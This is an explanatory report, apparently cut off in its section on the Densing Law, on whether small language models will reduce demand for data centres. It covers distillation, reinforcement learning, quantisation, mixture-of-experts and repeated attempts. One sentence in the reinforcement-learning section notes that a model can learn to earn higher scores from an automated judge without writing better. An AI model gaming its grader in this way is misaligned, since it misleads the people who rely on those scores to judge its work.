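# Small language models, the AI frontier and the case for data-centre investment

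## The argument and the terms it depends on

A small language model is an AI system that reads and writes text and that one person can run at useful speed on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Most people use AI through services such as ChatGPT, which send their requests to far larger models in data centres. Small models now do much of what the largest ones did a year or two earlier. Some investors have concluded from this that AI work will move onto machines that people own, leaving many of the data centres now being built without customers.

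Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are the chief hyperscalers, the industry's term for the biggest cloud companies. Their combined capital spending may reach $990 billion in 2027, according to Li Jia (2026), in *Small models deployed locally "snatch" demand for cloud computing*, a Chinese-language account of a research note by the investment bank Jefferies. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as buildings, power supply and servers, and not all of it is for AI.

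### What a language model is, and why size costs money

A language model produces text by predicting likely sequences of words from patterns, as the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, describes it. The model processes text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It takes in a request as a string of tokens and writes its reply one token at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers learned during training. In training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust the parameters after each error. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

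A model's size is the number of parameters it has. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses these models to explain that size matters because each parameter is a separate number that the computer must hold in working memory. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to Best Practice AI's weekly news digest, *AI's next phase is a squeeze between capital intensity and price collapse* (2026). That is about 500 times as many as the largest GPT-2 has.

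At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits each, the same model needs 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. GLM-5.2 would still need about 375 gigabytes at four bits.

Larger models also need more processing. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses, so a reply of 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 20 billion parameters takes about 40 trillion operations. Training takes around three times as much arithmetic per token, over trillions of tokens, and the developer pays for all of it before the model has any customers. Firms accepted these costs because models with more data and computing power tend to perform better, which is how the business school MIT Sloan describes the industry's reasoning.

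The processing a model needs also depends on how much it writes. Martens (2025), an economist at the think tank Bruegel, says a shift began in mid-2024 from expensive initial training to cheaper fine-tuning and models that "reason" for longer before replying. Models reason by writing extra tokens. The processing needed for inference is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used multiplied by the number of tokens written, so a small model that writes ten times as much can need as much processing as a model ten times its size.

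### Where small ends

The most useful definition of a small language model is based on where it can run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be practical. The size limit therefore rises as devices improve. For 2025, the researchers were comfortable counting most models below 10 billion parameters as small.

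Other researchers set different upper limits on the size of a small model. *Less Is More* (2026), on building a language model into a phone app, sets the limit at about 3 billion parameters. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) criticises definitions as inconsistent and notes that some set the limit at 1 billion.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI, is the study that matters most to the investment argument, and it uses a far broader definition. It counts a model as local if it has up to 20 billion *active* parameters. Many recent models consist of numerous sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. The active parameters are the ones used for that token, and they determine how much energy and time it takes. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because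 the machine has to store every sub-network in case the next token needs it.

Because the study classifies local models by active parameters, its local group includes GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters in total. At four bits per parameter, the model fits in the 128 gigabytes of memory on a top-specification Apple M4 Max computer, which is sold to consumers but is not a typical office computer. GPT-OSS-120B also meets the study's definition of a cloud model, which is one with at least 100 billion parameters. Counting active parameters is reasonable for a study of energy use, but total size matters at least as much to an investor who wants to know what work existing laptops could take over. This affects how the study's results should be read, because GPT-OSS-120B is its best single local performer.

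### Small, open-weight and local

People in this debate use "small", "open-weight" and "local" almost interchangeably, but the terms describe different things. "Small" refers to a model's size. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights (another name for the parameters) that anyone may download and run. "Local" means that the model runs on the user's own machine.

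GLM-5.2 is open-weight, but it is so large that hardly anyone who uses it runs it at home. *Cheaper AI is better*, Soni's Reuters news analysis of 29 June 2026, cites a note by the bank Citi on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. Open models' share of the tokens handled there rose from 34% in January 2026 to 65% in June. This rise is almost no evidence about local computing, because the companies that answer OpenRouter's requests do so from data centres.

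A small model can also run in a data centre. The Nvidia researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and they describe serving software built for both the cloud and devices. A cloud company can therefore switch its customers to smaller models, cut its prices and keep their business. A model that runs on a device need not be open either, since a manufacturer can build it in without publishing the parameters.

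### Five claims

The case against the data centres is best read as five claims, each resting on the one before.

1. Small models will reach today's frontier, meaning the capability of the best public models of late 2026.
2. That capability will be enough for most of the work people want done.
3. The work will then move to users' own machines.
4. Total demand for central computing will therefore fall short of what the builders have planned for.
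5. The data centres will not earn back what they cost.

Joachim Klement, an investment strategist, makes most of this argument in a few paragraphs of *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast* (2026). He starts from the Stanford study's comparison of small and large models and concludes, "We need many fewer data centres than we think." He may be right, but a reader who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a 33% chance.

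Small models may well come to match the best models of late 2026, but that might not be enough, because by then customers may be paying for jobs that no model of late 2026 could do. Much of the growth in AI use comes from agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a job over many steps. Klement concedes that small models succeed in fewer than half of agentic tasks.

Even if the model is capable enough, an employer still has to choose between running it on staff laptops and renting it from a cloud company. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, points out that local inference shifts costs to hardware, memory, energy and management rather than removing them. He expects a mixture, with private, repetitive or time-critical work on the device and harder work in the cloud. He also warns that Intel, one of the most vocal advocates of local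 AI, has a commercial interest in it because it sells processors.

Data centres could stay busy even if much AI computing moved to devices. If a share *s* of all AI computing moves to devices while total AI use grows to *G* times its present level, demand for data-centre computing becomes (1 − *s*) × *G* times what it is now. Klement thinks small models can already replace 70% to 80% of the tasks expected to run on large ones. If 70% of tasks move to devices, and we make the simplifying but false assumption that all tasks need equal computing, data-centre demand shrinks only if total use grows less than about 3.3-fold. If use grows fourfold, data-centre demand rises by 20%. That could still be disastrous for a company that had built for a doubling, so the claim depends on how demand grows relative to companies' plans as well as on the share of tasks that moves.

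Some early evidence shows use of cheap models and total spending rising together. Vercel, a cloud-hosting company whose gateway connects customers to many AI models, reports that in July 2026 open-weight models passed a third of the gateway's volume, at about a seventh of frontier prices. The average price per token fell 13.6% that month, but customers' spending through the gateway was up 74% since May. Part of that rise may come from new customers. All of this traffic is also cloud traffic, so it offers evidence about the effect of cheaper models but not about what happens when work moves from the cloud to local machines.

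The final step, from weak demand to lost money, can fail because owners may have tenants on long contracts or may find other uses for the processors. Investors can also lose money when demand is strong, if prices are too low to cover costs. *Jefferies Warns AI Malinvestment, Not Chip Supply, Could End Tech Rally*, from the news agency ANI (2026), reports that in June 2026 Jefferies saw the greatest danger to the technology rally in investors realising that the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic would not earn a return. The same Jefferies analysts stayed positive on makers of memory chips because they expected cheaper AI to raise total use.

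### Reaching a level and closing a gap

People who disagree about small models are often answering different questions. Some are considering when small models will reach a fixed level of capability, such as the best available in late 2026. Others are considering whether small models are gaining on the moving frontier, which is the best capability available at each later date.

Small models can reach a given frontier level without closing the gap with the frontier. Suppose they always match what the frontier achieved 18 months earlier (the number is only for illustration). They would reach the frontier's December 2026 level in June 2028, so a prediction that they will reach that level would come true. But the frontier would have advanced for another 18 months by then, and the gap in capability would equal that progress. If progress speeds up, the gap grows even though the lag is still 18 months.

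The gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which the frontier advances, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. Harold Byun, head of the security start-up BlueRock, told Soni that open models used to trail the leaders by more than a year and now trail by roughly four months. If the frontier were now advancing three times as fast, the gap in capability would be about as wide as before. Byun's estimate is also for open-weight models, some of them as large as GLM-5.2, so it cannot be used as the lag for a model that fits on a laptop.

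The investment argument requires only that small models reach a fixed level of capability, provided that most customers will be content with it. If customers keep paying for the best model available, the argument depends instead on the gap between small models and the advancing frontier. Some researchers expect that gap to narrow too. MIT Sloan reports modelling by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and a colleague in which returns from extra computing diminish until the biggest spenders have little advantage left.

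### Who argues what in 2026

The idea predates the current alarm. *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, December 2025) reported predictions from within the industry that compact, specialised models on laptops would displace very large ones. The idea reached a wider financial audience in June 2026 through two Reuters pieces that are easy to confuse. The earlier one is a column by Klement, which Best Practice AI lists under the title *The future of AI may be small, cheap and unprofitable*. It is one strategist's opinion and relies on the Stanford study.

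Soni's analysis, at the end of the month, reported that executives at Microsoft, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had said smaller, cheaper models could handle a big share of corporate needs. Soni noted that a shift to such models could hurt revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then preparing for possible share listings, while investors were already reassessing AI valuations. The evidence is mostly about price. Companies were overrunning their AI budgets, and some Chinese models were priced as low as 18 cents per million tokens, against an average of about $4 for the top models. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone running a model on a laptop. The explicit link between *local* models and the two companies' valuations comes from Klement, who made it in August.

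Jefferies, too, has made more than one argument. The September note that Li describes is based on small models running locally. It cites the same Stanford study as Klement, so the two are not independent sources. In October the bank's strategist Chris Wood predicted "massive capital destruction" in the United States, according to Long Yue's *Jefferies warns of a "2008 moment"* (also in Chinese). Wood's reasons were cheap Chinese open-weight models and the hyperscalers' dependence on two loss-making customers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

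On the other side, the hyperscalers and the AI laboratories have mostly made their case by spending money. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reports that Anthropic, short of computing capacity, rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Google, which has its own data centres, agreed to rent about 110,000 more processors from SpaceX until June 2029, according to TheWhiteBox, a newsletter citing Reuters. These deals are good evidence that capacity is short in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it will still be short in 2029.

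Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a general version of the builders' case when the company released a lightweight model for anyone to download in August 2026. He argued that free AI means more demand for chips, as reported in International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Nvidia sells processors for both desktop machines and data centres, so it has something to gain wherever the models run, though Klement doubts that desktop chips would earn it the same margins.

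## How a small model is given a large model's abilities

The case against investing in data centres starts from the claim that small models will reach today's frontier. Small models have caught up with older frontier models, but how far this continues depends on where the gains came from. Some methods produce new gains whenever a better large model appears, while others can produce only a fixed amount of improvement in total.

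### Learning from a teacher

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that sorts photographs might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities show which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

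Their simplest test used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the researchers also trained the small network to match the probabilities the large one gave each digit, its errors fell to 74. They then repeated the exercise with every 3 removed from the small network's training images. At first it answered "3" too rarely, but once they corrected this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned their shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

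Given the text "She poured the tea into a", a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To distil a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student), a developer feeds both the same text, compares their probabilities, and adjusts the student's parameters slightly to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, repeating this over billions of tokens.

Training works by reducing a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model did. *KDExplainer* (2021) gives the standard distillation loss as a weighted sum of two parts. With a scaling factor that Hinton and colleagues recommend, it is:

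Loss = (1 − *λ*) × CE + *λ* × *T*² × KL

CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the actual next word. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum, over every possible word, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The sum is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts compared with the text.

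The temperature *T* flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, so unlikely words count for more. The developer raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher temperature also weakens the corrections from the KL part, roughly in proportion to 1/*T*², so the developer multiplies that part by *T*² to compensate.

Suppose that the text continues with "cup" and that only three words are possible. Two students are in training, and the temperature is 2.

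| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B | Teacher at *T* = 2 | A at *T* = 2 | B at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.555 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| mug | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| shoe | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.094 | 0.193 | 0.334 |

Both students gave "cup" a probability of 0.60, so their cross-entropy is the same, 0.51, and ordinary training would score them equally. But student B gave "shoe" a higher probability than "mug". The divergence from the teacher is 0.039 for A and 0.180 for B, or 0.15 and 0.72 after multiplying by four. With *λ* at 0.5, the total loss is 0.33 for A and 0.62 for B. Training will therefore adjust B much more than A, and raise the probability B gives to "mug".

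Flattening seems to matter less for language models than it did for digits. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large study at Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at a temperature of 1, which means no flattening. When they dropped the cross-entropy part, the results were statistically similar to those of the best mixture.

### From probabilities to worked answers

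Matching probabilities requires access to them, and a company that sells its model over the internet can choose to return only text. Many developers therefore train the student on text the teacher has written. This is commonly called "distillation", but *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that the term is strictly wrong. Each token of text is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it gives the student less information than the full set would. But the text can contain a complete chain of reasoning from problem to answer, which web pages seldom do.

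The usual procedure starts with problems that have checkable answers. The developer has the large model write several solutions to each problem, including its reasoning, and discards those that reach a wrong answer. The small model then trains on the remaining solutions with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, as it would on any other text. Without the filter, it would also copy the large model's mistakes.

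The best-known case dates from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and, as it reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them. Epoch AI puts the total at about 4 billion tokens, which is very little by the standards of training. (Its newsletter describes the students as learning from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's own account has them learning from generated text.)

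GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, on which guessing scores about 25%. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, the ordinary chat version of one of the models DeepSeek used, scored 47% in Epoch AI's comparison of models that fit on a consumer graphics card. The version distilled from R1 scored 62%, and R1 scored 71.5%, so training on those 4 billion tokens closed about three fifths of the gap between the ordinary model and R1.

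Smaller students kept less. DeepSeek's own measurements also cover AIME, an American school mathematics competition:

| Model | Total parameters | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 62.1 | 72.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49.1 | 55.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 33.8 | 28.9 |

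The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, which scored 9.3. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the student was not far above guessing, while GPT-4o scored about 50. A method for working through mathematics problems evidently fits into a model of this size more easily than scientific knowledge does. The scores need some care, because Epoch AI lists the 14-billion-parameter student at 48 on GPQA Diamond, eleven points below DeepSeek's figure, although the two sources agree about the 32-billion-parameter student.

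### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

It would be natural to assume that the best teacher is the strongest one available. Busbridge and colleagues found otherwise. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. Its outline is simple:

Student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation error

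The imitation error shrinks when the student has more parameters or trains on more tokens. It grows when the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to reproduce. At first, improving the teacher still helps the student, because the teacher's own error falls by more than the imitation error rises. Beyond a point that depends on the student, the imitation error rises faster than the teacher's error falls, and the student gets worse.

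Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the size of the student determines the best size of teacher. The Apple team treats that as a special case, because in its experiments the teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss, compared with the loss the student could have achieved alone. The best teacher for a phone-sized model may therefore be a middling one.

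The same study found that ordinary training always caught up with distillation once the student had enough data or computing power, and that the smallest students reached that point soonest. If a developer has to train a teacher in order to make a single student, training the student directly is a better use of resources. Distillation saves computing only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's training stops before the point where ordinary training catches up.

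Even when the teacher has already been trained, running it takes substantial compute. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. An 8-billion-parameter student therefore needs about 48 billion operations per training token. A 70-billion-parameter teacher needs 140 billion to supply its probabilities for that token, nearly three times as much as the student's own training. A developer can spread this computation over several students by storing the probabilities and reusing them.

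These results come from the first and longest stage of training, on English web text, and measure prediction error. They don't cover the later stage in which R1's students learned from worked solutions, so they can't show that a frontier model is a bad source of such solutions.

### Dependence on the teacher's owner

Distilling a small model requires a large model that somebody has paid to train and has let others use. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. Part of its evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI newsletter that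 gives the estimate, would be "pretty surprised" if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the full range of its abilities.

That ratio is close to the one investors care about. A model a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's 753-billion-parameter model, fits comfortably on a laptop. If Ho is right, a laptop model cannot gain all of a current frontier model's abilities in one step, and the rest have to come from other methods or from later generations of students.

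Owners have begun to guard their models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens through at least 10 million exchanges. That is about 25 times the text that R1's students needed, so a safeguard that only catches collection on MiniMax's scale might let through enough to train a useful student. Collectors are also finding increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

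Still, the safeguards appear to have slowed at least one developer. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but did not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source partly attributed the delay to better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. New American limits on renting advanced chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing, but that forecast concerns chips, not access to teacher models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* discusses chip limits and distillation defences together, which makes sense because the companies depend on both chips and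 teacher models.

GLM-5.5 is too large to run on a laptop, but its delay matters for small models because large open-weight models are convenient teachers. Anyone with the hardware can run one, read its full output probabilities and distil it without asking permission. If closed laboratories cut off the makers of large open models, the small models distilled from them would fall behind too, perhaps by a few months.

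Laboratories could also keep their best models to themselves or to chosen customers, which Epoch AI lists as another limit on catching up. If a laboratory uses a model internally for six months before release, and outsiders then need four months to make a student, the lag is ten months, and the outsiders could have shortened only the last four. Such secrecy would keep small models further behind the frontier as it moves, but it would do much less to stop them reaching today's frontier, which is by definition the level of models already on public sale.

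An owner can still distil its own model. Google did so for its open-weight Gemma family, and OpenAI sells "mini" versions of its main models. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall. Small models would therefore still exist under tighter defences, but the large laboratories would have more control over how good they are and who may download them.

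The gain from distillation can be repeated as long as teachers remain available. In May 2025 an 8-billion-parameter student of an updated R1 scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, in Epoch AI's comparison, against the 49 that DeepSeek had reported for its 7-billion-parameter student in January. The later student had a newer base model as well as a better teacher, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the teacher.

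### Reinforcement learning

A model can also improve by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the developer has it attempt problems with checkable answers and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version draws 16 attempts at each question and scores each by how many standard deviations its result is above or below the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

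That arithmetic may explain why the method works better on models that are already fairly good. DeepSeek first tried it on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. On the far larger base model behind R1, the same method raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

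To compare the two methods, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. It scored 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 47.0% on AIME. A distilled model of the same size scored 62.1% and 72.6%, and training it took much less computing. Size is not the only factor in how well reinforcement learning works, though. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for its ordinary version.

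The two methods can also be combined. *DeepSeek-R1* left reinforcement learning out of its student models' training to isolate the effect of distillation, and says that adding it could improve them substantially. Developers can keep improving a model this way as long as they can find new problems with reliable checks and pay for the attempts. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Open-ended writing has no such check, and a model can learn to earn higher scores from an automated judge without writing any better.

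### Training past the cheapest point

For a given training budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that the lowest loss came at about 20 training tokens per parameter, which means a model with 8 billion parameters should train on about 160 billion tokens. That rule leaves out the cost of running the model after training. A small model is cheaper to run on every request, so the savings can justify training it well past the point where a larger model would have been a better use of the training budget. Researchers call this over-training, although the term doesn't imply a mistake.

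Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models were trained on 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests. At that ratio, an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on 3.2 trillion tokens and costs 20 times as much to train as it would under the Chinchilla rule.

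Busbridge and colleagues use a formula that shows why this gets harder:

Loss = *E* + (*A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ)ᵞ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training on more text shrinks only the *D* term. If *β* is 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), 20 times as much text removes about 60% of that term. Another twentyfold increase removes about 60% of what is left, and would take the 8-billion-parameter model to 64 trillion tokens. Only a bigger model can reduce the *N* term.

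Developers can repeat over-training, but each round costs many times more than the last and brings a smaller improvement. Over-training also weakens the case for distillation in the first stage of training, because the more text a small model trains on, the closer it comes to the point where ordinary training works as well as learning from a teacher model.

### Fewer bits per parameter

The methods so far improve a model of a given size. Quantisation makes an existing model take up less memory. The arithmetic is parameters times bits, divided by eight to give bytes:

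| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | 3.75 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 125 GB |

At four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters fits on a good consumer graphics card, but one with a trillion needs far more memory than any laptop has.

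Four bits can represent only 16 values. The software divides the parameters into small groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 levels. In a group whose levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each rounding adds a small error, but most of these errors do little harm.

Real programs need more memory than the table implies. In another Apple study, *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) used a four-bit model with a nominal 7 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 3.5 GB, but they took up 5.57 GB, and the whole program's memory use peaked at 11.73 GB on the team's test server. Four-bit formats also store the scales and usually keep some parameters at higher precision, and the program needs working memory for the text it is handling.

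The same team tested how far rounding can go by comparing 16-bit and one-bit versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. On four sets of programming problems, the one-bit version's first-attempt success rate was between 2.2 and 8.3 percentage points lower, a modest loss given that it needs less than a tenth of the memory.

The gain from quantisation is close to a one-off. Going from 16 bits per parameter to four cuts memory to a quarter, and going from four to one cuts it to a quarter again. After that, making the model smaller means removing parameters. Many people who run models at home already use four-bit versions, so they have made the first of these two cuts. Quantising new models keeps the saving but doesn't add to it.

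### Using part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. A small router picks which experts to use.

Two Qwen models released on the same day in April 2025 show the effect of using only some of a model's parameters for each token. One uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters, while the other uses only 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion. In Epoch AI's comparison, the first scored 66.8 on GPQA Diamond and the second scored 62 with about a tenth of the arithmetic. Both still need about 15 GB of memory when each parameter is stored in four bits.

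R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its 32-billion-parameter student uses all of its parameters for every token, so it does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1. Distillation mainly reduced the memory needed, from about 336 GB to about 16 GB at four bits per parameter.

Developers can cut computation further by splitting models into more experts and using a smaller share of them for each token, but this does not reduce the memory a model needs. Data centres can spread one model over many processors, so they benefit at least as much as smaller machines do.

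### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A trained model can give better answers if it uses more computation on each request. On a set of mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

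Another approach is to ask the model each question several times and take the most common answer. With 64 attempts per question, the 7-billion-parameter student of R1 rose from 55.5% to 83.3% on AIME, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. But if the answers are equally long, the student's 64 attempts take about twelve times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. Voting also helps little when the right answer is rare. With 64 attempts, GPT-4o rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

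When answers can be checked, one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If *p* is zero, more attempts will not help.

Galanti and colleagues put this to work on programming problems. They gave a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters eight attempts in parallel and compared it with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that had one. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

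| Test | 7 billion, eight attempts | 14 billion, eight attempts | 32 billion, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8 | 79.4 | 77.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4 | 89.5 | 85.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7 | 66.3 | 56.6 |

The smaller model matched the larger one on one test and beat it on the other three, though only narrowly on LiveCodeBench. It used less than a quarter of the memory and, on an Nvidia B200 data-centre processor, finished between 1.3 and 5.9 times as fast. On two Apple machines, the team instead compared the 7-billion-parameter model with the 14-billion one. The 7-billion model needed only two to four attempts to match one attempt by the larger model, and was still faster and used less energy. Eight attempts don't take eight times as long, because a machine with a single user has spare arithmetic capacity.

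The result depends on how the system chose among the eight programs. It ran each one on visible tests and kept those that passed. From these it picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of the model's confidence. If none passed, it applied the same rule to all eight. The researchers then marked the chosen program with separate, hidden tests.

Few office requests come with tests. When a four-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model had to write its own, with eight attempts, it scored between 1.1 and 3.9 points below the 32-billion-parameter model. On BigCodeBench, even 50 attempts reached only 53.5% with the model's own tests, against 67.9% with the supplied ones, because many wrong programs passed the same model-written tests as correct ones. On LiveCodeBench, 500 attempts produced no correct solution for 57% of the problems, so a better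 way of choosing among the attempts could not have solved them.

The study covers short programming tasks with one request and one reply, and the 32-billion-parameter model dates from 2024 and is not close to today's frontier. The study is good evidence that a small model can often produce a right answer that it doesn't give on its first attempt, but weaker evidence about tasks such as writing a letter to a client, which no program can mark.

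Most of the gain from retrying also comes early. On MBPP+, the 7-billion-parameter model got 83% of its eventual improvement from the first four attempts and 93% from the first eight. A better model can start the process again, but so can a bigger one. With eight attempts each, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on all four tests. Retrying can lift a small model to the level a larger one reached in a single attempt, but it does little to close the gap once the larger model retries too.

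## How fast the size and cost of a given capability fall

Each year, developers can reach a given test score with fewer parameters, less training compute and a lower running cost. These are three separate rates, and people often confuse them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates, which work out as halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is for the compute needed to train a model and the last is for the cost of running one, so their similarity doesn't mean that they agree.

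| What falls, for a fixed test score | Estimated fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11-fold | 3.5 months |
| Training compute (the arithmetic done in training) | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Price of running the test | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| The same price, without cheaper hardware and competition | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

Parameters decide whether a model fits on a laptop. Training compute matters to whoever makes the model, and price to whoever rents it.

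The model size needed for a given capability can fall while the compute needed for training rises. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³. If the two models get the same score, the smaller one does so with about an eighth of the parameters but about a third more training compute.

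### Parameters: the Densing Law

The usual source for the first rate is *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), in which Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing set out to measure how much ability a model has per parameter. The team also makes MiniCPM, a series of small models for phones and other devices.

They began with a family of small reference models, which differ in size but share a training recipe. From these they fitted one curve that predicts a model's loss on the test questions from its parameters and training tokens, and a second, S-shaped curve that predicts its score from its loss. Together, the two curves give the score that a reference model of any size should get. Read backwards, they turn any model's score into a size, which the team calls its effective parameter size. Capability density is then a simple ratio:

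Density = effective size / actual size

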